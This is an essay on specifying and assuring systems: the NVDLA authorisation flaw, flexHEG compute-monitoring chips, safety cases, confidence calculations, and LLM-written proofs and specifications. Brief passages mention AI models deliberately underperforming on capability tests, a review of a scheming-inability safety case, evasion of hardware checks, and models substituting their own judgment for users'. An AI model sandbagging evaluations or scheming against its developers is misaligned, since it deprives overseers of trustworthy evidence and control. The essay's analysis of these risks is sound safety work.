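For every request, if the module forwards it, its sender is authorised.

The tests sent 31 requests without authorisation, and the module forwarded 30 of them. It also accepted the other, which was for an unused address. Each request has 50 bits: 16 for the address, 32 for the data and 2 for the type of request. None of these bits identifies the sender, so the module couldn't apply the rule even if its designers added a check. Jackson's lift computer couldn't identify its passengers either.

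Hasan and colleagues suggest blocking unauthorised requests before they reach the module, adding the sender's identity to each request, or making acceptance depend on an authorisation check. They don't claim that every product containing NVDLA is vulnerable, since the surrounding chip may already block such requests. In that case, "only authorised requests arrive" is a domain assumption that the chip's designers have to verify. Simulation was enough to show the violation because a single forwarded unauthorised request breaks the rule. They would need a proof to show that a repaired module never breaks it.

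### Chip requirements from a governance aim

A specification can also start from a policy aim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for states to verify each other's claims about AI development without learning how the models work. One such claim is that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The proposed design, flexHEG, puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which monitors the data going in and out and signs statements about the chip's work.

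Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, break six aims down into 25 lower-level requirements and give a reason for each. Some examples are:

| Aim | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees about past and future work | Access to data about the chip's work | The second processor needs it to check a claim |
| Guarantees about past and future work | Control over the chip's use | A promise about the future has to be enforceable |
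| Security against evasion | Resistance to physical attack | An owner could otherwise disable the checks |
| Little burden on developers | Few false alarms | False alarms would disrupt legitimate work |

Most of these are still softgoals. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might accept an extra cost of 1–2% normally, 5% to comply with regulation and 20% with strong political support. They don't say how many false alarms count as few. That number matters because enforcing promises about the future requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when it detects tampering. A more sensitive detector stops more attackers but also disables more chips by mistake.

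The number of operations is also only a proxy for whether a model is dangerous, which is what the states care about. Testing the model's capabilities would be more direct, but a developer could train it to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a "very difficult open problem".

The hardware must also be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading chip designs could take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would stay useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, developers could have kept using chips without the hardware until about the end of 2028. Adding the parts to existing chips would be quicker, but they might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

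## Arguing from test evidence back to the original goal

A manufacturer that derives requirements in this way ends up with a set of passed checks. The sign detector misses the sign in no more than 10% of the test images, the inference model produces its output in time, and the chip corrects the bit flips that engineers inject. These results don't yet show that the warning system is safe enough, because the engineers may have made a mistake in deriving the checks from the goal.

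The requirements may omit a subgoal. Pai's requirements limit missed signs but not false warnings, so a device that gave a warning at every junction could meet the 10% limit on misses. An assumption may be false, such as the assumption that misses on successive images are independent. Or the evidence may be too weak, as with Durand and colleagues' 3,488 test images, which came from only 9 flights.

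More testing helps mainly when the evidence is weak, and even then its benefit is limited. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider a system that has run for n hours without failing. Someone who knows nothing else about the system can give it only about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failing. An engineer who was already 95% confident that it contained no critical faults can expect about 10n more hours without a critical failure. That prior confidence must be justified by an argument, which is harder to make for a neural network, whose developers expect it to get some images wrong.

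### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated context. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) gives the standard definition, which also requires the argument to be auditable, meaning that an outsider can check it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Inquiries recommended safety cases after disasters like the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and many industries now use them.

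Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of a pump that gives patients insulin:

- Claim: the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- Context: a design document identifies the pump, and a user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
- Argument: the pump is adequately safe because its makers have dealt with each hazard in their log, namely low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.
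- Evidence: the test results, analyses and records that support the claim about each hazard.

The argument works only if the log is complete. If the log omitted electric shock, a pump that shocked people could satisfy all three claims about hazards and still injure someone. Bloomfield and Rushby call "the log contains every hazard" a side-claim, a statement that has to be true for the subclaims to establish the claim above them. Writing it down makes someone responsible for showing that the hazard analysis was thorough. The completeness condition in a goal tree serves the same purpose.

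### A small case for the sign detector

AMLAS produces a safety case for a learned component. The table shows a simple one for the aircraft sign detector, using Pai's figures. "Safe enough" means the warning malfunctions on at most one flight in 1,000. The domain, daylight taxiing at a list of named airports, is invented. Each statement supports the one above it, provided the assumption beside it is true.

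| Statement | Assumption needed to support the statement above |
|---|---|
| The warning system is safe enough in this domain | None, as this is the top claim |
| The learned component fails to confirm at most 1 sign in 5,000 | The safety analysis found every way the warning can fail, and the other parts keep within their limits |
| In use, the inference model misses at most 11.2% of images | Misses on successive images are independent |
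| The inference model missed 10% of the signs in the test set | The test images are independent and represent the domain |
| The test log shows 2,639 misses in 26,393 images | The labels are right, and the test used the same software and chip as the aircraft |

An assessor should reject this case at the third row, because dirt on the lens can spoil all 12 images of a sign. The engineers could replace the lower three rows with a test in which the whole component misses no signs on about 34,500 approaches. They would then have to assume that the approaches are independent, which is easier to defend because glare on one approach has little bearing on another approach at a different airport a month later. The first assumption also fails, because the case doesn't cover false warnings. The case needs a second branch to show that the component rarely confirms a sign that isn't there.

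Inferring the miss rate in use from the test result is an example of what Bloomfield and Rushby describe as going from "something measured" to "something useful". They illustrate the danger with bombers from the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. The sample included only planes that had survived, so these figures wrongly suggested that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes hit in the engines had tended not to come back, and advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. The detector's test set could mislead in a similar way if labellers marked only the signs they could see, because signs hidden by glare would never enter the test.

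In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) outlined an assurance case for a whole self-driving vehicle. It includes a claim that the vehicle will remain trustworthy as its surroundings and the threats to it change. No test before release can establish that claim on its own. They also concluded that proofs of local robustness around individual images don't support a claim that the whole system is robust.

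### Notations for drawing the argument

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now sets out its rules. In 2014, about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the notation to the most advanced AI models. The consultancy Adelard developed the main alternative, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Trustworthiness derivation trees are a simplified form that computers can check.

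| Part of the case | GSN | CAE | Trustworthiness derivation tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | Logical formula at a node |
| Context | Context element beside the goal | More precise claim below the vague one | Description attached to the node |
| Argument | Strategy | Argument, often with a side-claim | Rule linking a node to those below it |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | Leaf of the tree |

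How a notation treats context affects what reviewers are likely to question. In GSN, an engineer can attach the definition "safe enough means one malfunction in 1,000 flights" to the top goal as context. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of CAE, the engineer writes the vague claim and the precise claim separately and justifies the step between them. A reviewer who thinks the threshold is too lax can then object to that specific step.

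Supporters of the two notations also disagree about how strong each step must be. Hawkins regards most safety arguments as inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims and side-claim to imply the claim completely, because any gap could hide a safety flaw. Their rule makes gaps easier to find but doesn't remove the uncertainty. An engineer who isn't sure the hazard log is complete has an uncertain side-claim instead of an uncertain step.

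*Trustworthiness Derivation Tree*, a study by Deng, Chen and colleagues from Shanghai universities and Huawei, reduces the case to claims and the links between them. The researchers write each link as a rule in Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction. One rule might be that a process is trustworthy if its design, testing and delivery are. Engineers enter the lowest-level claims they have verified, and the program works out whether the top claim follows.

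In the team's example, nobody had verified that a "negative cases list" existed. The claim that developers had dealt properly with known negative cases therefore failed, and so did every claim above it, up to "trustworthiness". Prolog can find such a gap in a large tree of claims immediately, but it doesn't check whether the engineers' rules are valid, so they still have to justify each rule in some other way.

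Deng and colleagues piloted the trees in more than a dozen real software development scenarios and report that the trees helped them find and fix some subtle problems. While checking that software builds were consistent, for example, they found that changes to version tags needed better management and that comparing two files had to include comparing their attributes. The main difficulty was refining a property rigorously. They identified two common ways to do it, dividing a property into its components or following a process step by step, and expect to find more.

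These discoveries are useful, but the study doesn't compare the trees with an ordinary review or count the problems found, so it can't show that using the trees reveals more. The reported problems also concern the handling of code, not the behaviour of a learned component. Deng and colleagues saw automated reasoning as an advantage over GSN and CAE tools, but a tool for Assurance 2.0 can now check an argument's structure too.

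### How doubt accumulates

Suppose that a top claim needs ten claims to be true, and that engineers are 99% confident in each. The probability that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the ten doubts, which is 10%. In general, if dᵢ is the doubt about claim i:

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that this bound holds however the claims are related. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. If they can only fail together, for instance through a fault in a simulator they all depend on, it is 99%. Engineers who don't know how the claims are related can rely only on the 90% bound.

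In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components that all had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, and a complete case has many more components. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for claims about future attacks.

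A 10% doubt about the argument can matter far more than the failure rate the argument is meant to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two as follows:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

P is the confidence in the argument. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the sign detector misses one sign in 5,000. If they are wrong, its misses are not independent and it misses one sign in ten. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.01, which is 50 times the target. Reducing the 0.0002 to zero would hardly change this result, but resolving the doubt about independence would change it a lot.

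Adding up doubts is the wrong method when one piece of evidence makes up for the weaknesses of another. This is partly why Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for general use. In one of their examples, engineers have 95% confidence from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% from static analysis, which examines code without running it. If the two methods have unrelated weaknesses, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5% by their confidence that the methods are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%. This seems too pessimistic, since testing alone gave 95% and nothing in the static analysis counted against the claim.

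Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them gave implausible answers. In one case, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should first judge whether an argument is sound, and calculate only if it passes. This would exclude the case above, but reviewers would still have to do most of the work. The calculated numbers are more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether to let an aircraft fly.

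### Recording and answering doubts

In Assurance 2.0, anyone who doubts a step can attach an objection to it, called a defeater. Until someone resolves the defeater, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported rather than false. For example, a badly run test doesn't show that the detector is bad.

There are three ways to resolve a defeater. The sign detector could have one of each:

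- "Misses come together in low sun." Tests confirm this, so the engineers have to change the argument, the detector or its operational design domain.
- "The labellers overlooked signs hidden by glare." The engineers refute this by showing that the labels came from a surveyed map of each airport.
- "A bird may block the camera." The engineers accept this as a residual doubt, after showing that it would happen too rarely to matter.

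A project also needs to limit how many small doubts it accepts. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it might tolerate 10 unresolved minor warnings from an analysis tool, but not 100.

Some engineers measure progress by counting the doubts, or defeaters, they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives this count out of the total, such as 8 out of 10. This isn't an 80% probability, and the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A team could also raise its score by recording trivial defeaters and resolving them.

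Many published assurance cases mention no defeaters, meaning doubts about the case's argument. Researchers searched two decades of papers for *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) and often found only partial cases with no defeaters. They collected six safety arguments from 10 papers and sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories.

Outsiders may raise doubts that developers miss, but a proper review takes time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They checked the argument's scope and logic, brainstormed alternative arguments, and developed the three most promising into counter-cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers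 may first have to extract the argument from the documents, and that its writers often assume reviewers know the system as well as they do.

### Criticisms and replies

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". Hawkins groups the main criticisms of safety cases under three headings that fit this example. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to overlook contrary evidence (confirmation bias). They often write the case after the design is finished, when changes are expensive, and they may treat it as paperwork for the regulator. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made similar criticisms.

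Supporters reply that these are failures of practice. Haddon-Cave himself concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft, and the method's developers have long said that engineers should build the case alongside the system. Supporters describe the intention fairly, but a method that people can easily misuse still needs safeguards. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a related criticism, that the value of a case depends on the culture of the regulator who reads it.

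Hawkins proposes guarding against confirmation bias while the argument is being written. Engineers write one level of the argument, then look for challenges to it before writing the next. A challenge may be evidence that a claim is false, or a reason why the evidence doesn't support it. They also keep the argument about hazards separate from arguments about staff competence and tool quality, which can otherwise obscure it. This should make confirmation bias harder to sustain, but Hawkins only illustrates the method on the insulin pump and doesn't test whether it works.

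Engineers can also keep using a case after release by measuring whether its claims are still true. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the example of an automated vehicle that must respond when heavy snow takes it outside its operational design domain. The operator could monitor how often the vehicle fails to detect heavy snow. If it fails too often, the manufacturer might restrict the domain or change the sensors, and would then have to revise the argument.

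Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires a "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, but nobody has this for a large neural network. Pairing the network with a simpler guard that checks its outputs helps, but the assurance case must then show that the guard catches the network's dangerous mistakes.

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that little evidence shows they reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for their value is poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and accounts of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". The three writers reply that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, because accidents are rare, projects differ and companies seldom share data. They think the useful question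 is whether, and under what conditions, safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards.

This reply is reasonable, since abandoning every unproven safety activity would leave engineers with very few. But safety cases cost money that a company could spend on more testing or a better sensor. Habli and colleagues therefore call for studies that compare rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' work, including the possibility that safety cases do harm.

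## Why people still decide how requirements are broken down

An assurance case takes the wording of its top claim as given. For the sign warning, somebody first had to decide that "safe enough" meant a malfunction on at most one flight in 1,000. Language models can now write specifications, programs and proofs, so they could in principle make that decision too. It is easier to judge whether they should after separating three tasks that differ in how well anyone can check the result.

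### Three tasks

Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". A company that wants its automated cars to obey the rule has to do all three tasks.

| Task | Example for the overtaking car | Who usually does it | What can show that the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the words mean | "Cutting in" means leaving the other driver less than 2 seconds | Lawmakers, standards committees, manufacturers | An argument that another meaning would be better |
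| Translating the choice into a formal specification | A formula for when the car may start to move left | Engineers, sometimes with a language model | Contradictions, examples that the formula gets wrong, a reviewer's objection |
| Writing the program and proving that it meets the specification | Steering code, with a proof that it obeys the formula | Engineers and, increasingly, language models | A proof checker |

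Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a wrong proof does no harm. As the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. There is no comparable way to check the choice of 2 seconds.

### Proofs that models write

Formal verification used to take experts years, so it was practical for few software projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in collaboration with the startup Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

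Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team started by automatically converting existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the compiled program fail. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, but nobody has to read them because the checker verifies the proof.

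The specifications needed very little interpretation. Whoever wrote each fuzz test had already decided which parts of the library to call. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Practically every developer wants that, but it is a narrow property, since a program that reports every document as empty would never crash.

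OpenNET describes a more ambitious proof for zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel. Claude proved that the code conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the data format. RFC 1950 is written in English, so the value of the proof depends on how accurately the document was translated into logic.

*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to circuits. A language model first turns an English description into a contract, which is a formal specification written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model then makes one design decision at a time, and a separate program applies each decision only after Dafny proves that it preserves the contract. Finally, a conventional compiler turns the result into a hardware description in which every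 line traces back to a requirement.

The running example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of the numbers in two registers, a and b. The contract requires that the registers' greatest common divisor never change. The model proposes three cases: subtract b from a if a is larger, subtract a from b if b is larger, and do nothing if they are equal. Starting from 12 and 8, the registers go to 4 and 8, then to 4 and 4, so the answer is 4. If the model also adds a requirement that a + b shrink on every clock cycle, Dafny finds a counterexample, because a + b stays the same once the registers are equal. The search then goes back and tries another decision.

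A circuit that never changed either register would also satisfy this contract, because the greatest common divisor would stay the same. To keep the example short, Li and colleagues left out the requirement that the registers eventually become equal, and established it separately. A team that forgot this requirement could validly prove that a useless circuit satisfies the contract.

On 210 sound benchmark problems, the method's designs passed the tests for 202 with one model and 201 with another. When the same models wrote each circuit in one go, their designs passed for 198 and 200. The proofs barely raised the pass rate, but they are valuable because they cover behaviour that the tests miss. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44.2% of model-written designs that passed all of a benchmark's tests failed formal verification.

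In this project, the benchmark's creators wrote the English text and the model wrote the contract, which an engineer can amend before refinement starts. The team acknowledges that relying on people to validate the contracts is a limitation.

A model can also write the whole specification. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, asked Claude to formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. In their view, the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the zlib and circuit projects support their view.

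### Four premises

The case for having people choose the meaning, and approve the translation, has four premises:

- Vague words leave value choices open.
- A translation from prose has no formal original to check it against.
- Domain assumptions need knowledge of the world.
- Somebody must be accountable.

They are not equally strong, and each has a serious objection.

### Two versions of Rule 163

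Suppose a car has just overtaken another that is travelling at v metres per second. Let T(d) be the moment when the gap between them reaches d metres, and L the moment when the overtaking car starts to move left. Two engineers could formalise Rule 163 as follows, with times in seconds:

Version A: T(2v) ≤ L ≤ T(2v) + 1

Version B: T(10) ≤ L ≤ T(10) + 1

In each version, the left-hand inequality stands for "do not cut in" and the right-hand one for "as soon as you can". The engineer who wrote version A thinks an overtaking car has cut in if it is less than two seconds ahead of the other driver. The engineer who wrote version B thinks 10 metres is enough because the overtaking car is faster, so the gap keeps growing and the other driver doesn't need to brake.

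At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), version A requires a gap of 50 metres. If the overtaking car is 5 metres per second faster, the gap takes 8 seconds to grow from 10 metres to 50. Version B requires the car to start moving left within the first second, while version A forbids it until all 8 seconds have passed, so no car can obey both. Yet each version is precise and free of contradictions, so a solver would accept either.

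The choice between versions A and B affects who bears the risk. Under version B, the overtaken driver suddenly has a car 10 metres ahead, a distance that driver covers in 0.4 seconds. Under version A, the overtaking car may spend another 8 seconds on the wrong side of a two-way road. If an oncoming car were also travelling at 25 metres per second, the overtaking car would need 440 metres more clear road.

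Accident statistics could show how many crashes each version leads to, but people would still have to decide whether frightening the overtaken driver matters if no crash follows, and how many minor collisions are as bad as one head-on crash. Standards committees face the same kind of choice when they decide whether accuracy must hold for each group.

A better objection is that human drivers manage without a formula. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that much of the licence test checks whether learners interpret the rules the same way. Drivers therefore agree to some extent on what "cut in" means, and a model trained on what people write about driving may have learned the same meaning. It might well suggest a more sensible gap than a hurried engineer would.

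That is a good reason to ask a model for suggestions. But the gap that drivers typically leave may be a bad habit, and a manufacturer that programs it into a million cars turns that habit into a policy. Experts don't always agree either. In medical imaging, as Abeywickrama and colleagues point out, specialists vary in how they read the features behind fine distinctions, so whether a system "agrees with the radiologist" depends on which radiologist is consulted. Facts alone therefore don't settle what the rule means, though this doesn't yet show that a person has to choose the meaning.

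### Translation without an original

A compiler translates one formal language into another, so it's possible to prove that its output does the same as its input. A program can't compare a formula with an English sentence in this way, because the sentence has no exact meaning. Li and colleagues work around the problem by having a language model turn the contract back into English and compare the result with the original description. This catches some errors, but a model could repeat a misreading in both directions. If it took "cut in" to mean a gap under 10 metres, it might translate version B back as "return promptly without cutting in", and the two English texts would match.

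An engineer translating a requirement has no formal original to work from, just as a model doesn't. The lack of one is therefore a reason to prefer people only if they make fewer mistakes or have information the model lacks.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verified programs fail to do what the user wanted. It distinguishes three conditions that people tend to conflate when they call a program verified: the verifier accepts it, the proof concerns the specification, and the specification matches what the user wanted. One example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a non-negative answer, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it, and the verifier will accept the proof.

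In a reproduction of another team's published method, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of 164 programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, only 1.9% had a postcondition (a statement of what must be true when the program finishes) that used a definition from the specification. Another 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved that they terminate and are well formed, but not that they compute the right answer.

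The experiment shows how little "99.1% verified" can mean, but its figures are weak evidence of how well the model translates requirements. The example in the prompt had no postcondition, so the model was following its instructions. The check was also crude, because a good postcondition fails it if the program states the condition directly, without using a name from the specification.

The team's system, VCG, gives better evidence on translation. One AI agent writes the specification from the English problem, and others write the program and the proof. The system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Even so, 11.48% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.82% failed on another. If the tests and the software tools are right, each of those verified programs does something other than what the problem asked for. Vempaty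 and colleagues treat the rates as a rough measure, because a faulty test or compiler could also cause a failure. Hidden tests can also miss errors.

VCG succeeded from start to finish in only 7.79% of attempts on the second set. The best published figure cited for that set was 5.51%, by GPT-5.5, though the systems had different numbers of tries. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.7, so current error rates are probably lower.

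People also write faulty requirements. Li and colleagues audited the 236 problems in their three circuit benchmarks and found that 26, or 11%, had defects that affected the verdict. In 9 problems, the description and the tests contradicted each other. In another 9, the tests were unreliable, and some rejected the reference design. In the remaining 8, the description was ambiguous but the tests accepted only one reading. The 11% rate looks similar to VCG's, but the two measure different things. Neither team asked engineers to translate the same requirements as the models, so the results show that both people and models make mistakes but not which make more.

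On the 9 problems whose written descriptions contradict their tests, one rival system passed 6 or 8, depending on the underlying model, when it could use test results to improve its designs. Without access to the tests, it passed none or 1, so it had succeeded by departing from the descriptions. Li and colleagues' method, which derives designs from the descriptions, passed none of the 9, then passed 6 after the team rewrote the descriptions to agree with the tests. Because the method follows whichever description it is given, someone who knows what the circuit is for has to decide whether the original description or the tests are right.

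Models are useful for exposing such problems. Li and colleagues had a model list the behaviours that a contract left open and then produce five different designs. For each ambiguous problem, at least two of the designs behaved differently, so an engineer can see that there is a question to answer.

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) applies this idea to writing requirements. It proposes a tool, REACT, that uses a language model to list several readings of an English requirement in restricted English, a simplified form with an unambiguous grammar. REACT looks for situations where the readings differ and shows them to the user as concrete scenarios. The user accepts or rejects each scenario until one reading remains, which REACT then translates into logic.

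One example is a NASA rover that must "continue to move" along a path and reach a traffic cone. Suppose the rover stops for ten seconds to let someone pass and then drives on to the cone. The rover has failed if the requirement means that it must never stop, but it has succeeded if the requirement means only that it must eventually reach the cone. An engineer who can't read temporal logic can still say which meaning was intended.

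It is sensible for the model to list possible readings and the user to choose one, but the paper proposes the idea without reporting error rates. The user can reject readings but can't select one the model didn't list. Nobody has shown how often the list includes the right reading, or whether users would still choose correctly when tired from reviewing dozens of requirements.

A companion tool, SemaLens, then has to recognise the cone by comparing each camera image with a caption, and it counts the cone as encountered when their similarity score exceeds 0.4. The score might pass that threshold while the cone is still some distance ahead of the rover. The user who chose between scenarios in plain English has not approved the threshold, although it is now part of what "reaching the cone" means.

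Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose as a general rule for such tools that models may draft specifications, but engineers should not treat them as authorities on whether the drafts are right. Each draft needs checks on its syntax, whether its types agree, whether anything could satisfy it, its links to the system requirements, and whether it fits the system's observed behaviour. Both versions of Rule 163 could pass all of these checks. The checks would remove many bad translations, but a person would still have to choose among the good ones.

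So the premise is a reason to consult the people whose requirement it is, since they can say what they meant when shown a case, but it is not a reason for them to write the formula themselves.

### Knowledge of the world

Version B of Rule 163 relies on the overtaken driver keeping a steady speed. If that driver speeds up by 5 metres per second as the other car pulls in, the gap stops growing at 10 metres. Abeywickrama and colleagues raise the same difficulty with another passage in the Highway Code, under which drivers should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. An engineer can't specify this without making assumptions about what other drivers will do.

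Language models can draw on more knowledge of traffic, weather and machinery than most engineers have. Zheng and colleagues expect them to help find missing assumptions. A model given the design of the Warsaw aircraft's braking logic might have raised the possibility of a very light touchdown.

However, a model's general knowledge doesn't include the state of a particular machine, such as whether this garage cleans the camera lens or whether wear lets this lift coast for 10 inches instead of 8. Someone has to check in person or fit a sensor. Local knowledge also matters when engineers decide which situations to explore, so Bennaceur and colleagues ask stakeholders to help describe the scenarios and revise the requirements after failures.

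This is the weakest of the four premises. It shows that whoever writes the assumptions needs access to the facts, but a company could give an AI model access to them through inspection records and live measurements. Anthropic's proofs, for example, assume that the processor and operating system behave as modelled. That assumption has to be tested, and people have no special advantage at running the tests.

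### Someone to answer for the choice

If the car pulls in 10 metres ahead of a lorry and causes a crash, the people injured will want to know who decided that 10 metres was enough. An engineer can explain the decision, change it or lose a job over it, and a company can pay damages. There is no obvious equivalent of these for a model.

A critic could reply that the law already holds the company responsible, however it arrived at the figure, and that managers could answer for a model's work just as they routinely answer for other work they didn't do. This is true up to a point, since accountability doesn't require a person to write each formula, or even to come up with the 10 metres.

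The person who approves a figure must be able to judge it. An auditor under EN 18286 can check that someone with authority approved an accuracy limit, but the signature is little evidence of judgment if that person approved forty limits in an afternoon because the model is usually right. Approvers can come to trust a model too much, as drivers can with a car.

How the choice is presented to the approver therefore matters. Nobody could take meaningful responsibility for 600,000 lines of proof by reading them. Li and colleagues keep their contracts short and label each clause with the requirement it formalises, and REACT shows scenarios instead of formulas. For the overtaking car, a reviewer could watch a simulation of the return at 10 metres, seen from the overtaken driver's seat, and another of the extra 8 seconds facing oncoming traffic, and would then be able to defend a choice between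 them.

The best reasons for people to decide are accountability and the value choices that vague words leave open. Where facts don't settle how to share out a risk, the people exposed to it can reasonably ask who decided, on what grounds, and how to get the decision changed. Even if a model chose the same figure as a person would, and for better reasons, they would still have no answer to the question of who decided. The accountability argument applies to choices that distribute risk, and hardly at all to the thousands of smaller decisions, such as how to split a circuit into modules.

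### Leaving more to the model's judgment

All of this assumes that somebody should define a vague word before the system runs. The alternative is to leave the word vague and rely on the running system to apply it sensibly. Some developers of language models have moved toward this because they can't foresee most of what people will ask.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced changes to the company's public description of how its models should behave. It argues that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*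 (2026), OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style. The company still sets firm boundaries, and developers and then users direct the model within them.

The main argument for judgment is that fixed rules do badly in cases their writers didn't anticipate. Version A of Rule 163 keeps a car on the wrong side of the road until the gap reaches 50 metres, even if a lorry appears ahead. A sensible driver would return early. Engineers could add exceptions for oncoming traffic, ice, a cyclist in the gap and an ambulance behind, but they could never list every case. A system that understood why cutting in is bad might handle all of them.

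The drawback is that engineers can no longer say in advance what the system will do. In the relation D, S ⊨ R, S would be something like "returns to the left considerately", and no solver can derive anything from that. Engineers could still test the system by having people rate its behaviour in 1,000 situations, but the score would measure only agreement with those raters in those situations. If two raters disagree about a fifth of the cases, no system can agree with both of them on more than four-fifths.

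Written examples could make the values more definite. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes much of the spec but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. Mowshowitz adds that the five values often conflict, and that these conflicts are the hard cases. An engineer can use an example with an agreed answer as a test case, but two models could get identical scores on a set of easy examples and still behave differently whenever honesty and care conflict.

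The Model Spec also doesn't let the model choose values. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail its users when they most need it, but that one that privately decides what they "really" want is "substituting its own judgment". OpenAI wants the model to point out what a person may have overlooked and leave the decision to that person. This works in a conversation about an angry email, but there is no time for it when a car has just overtaken another.

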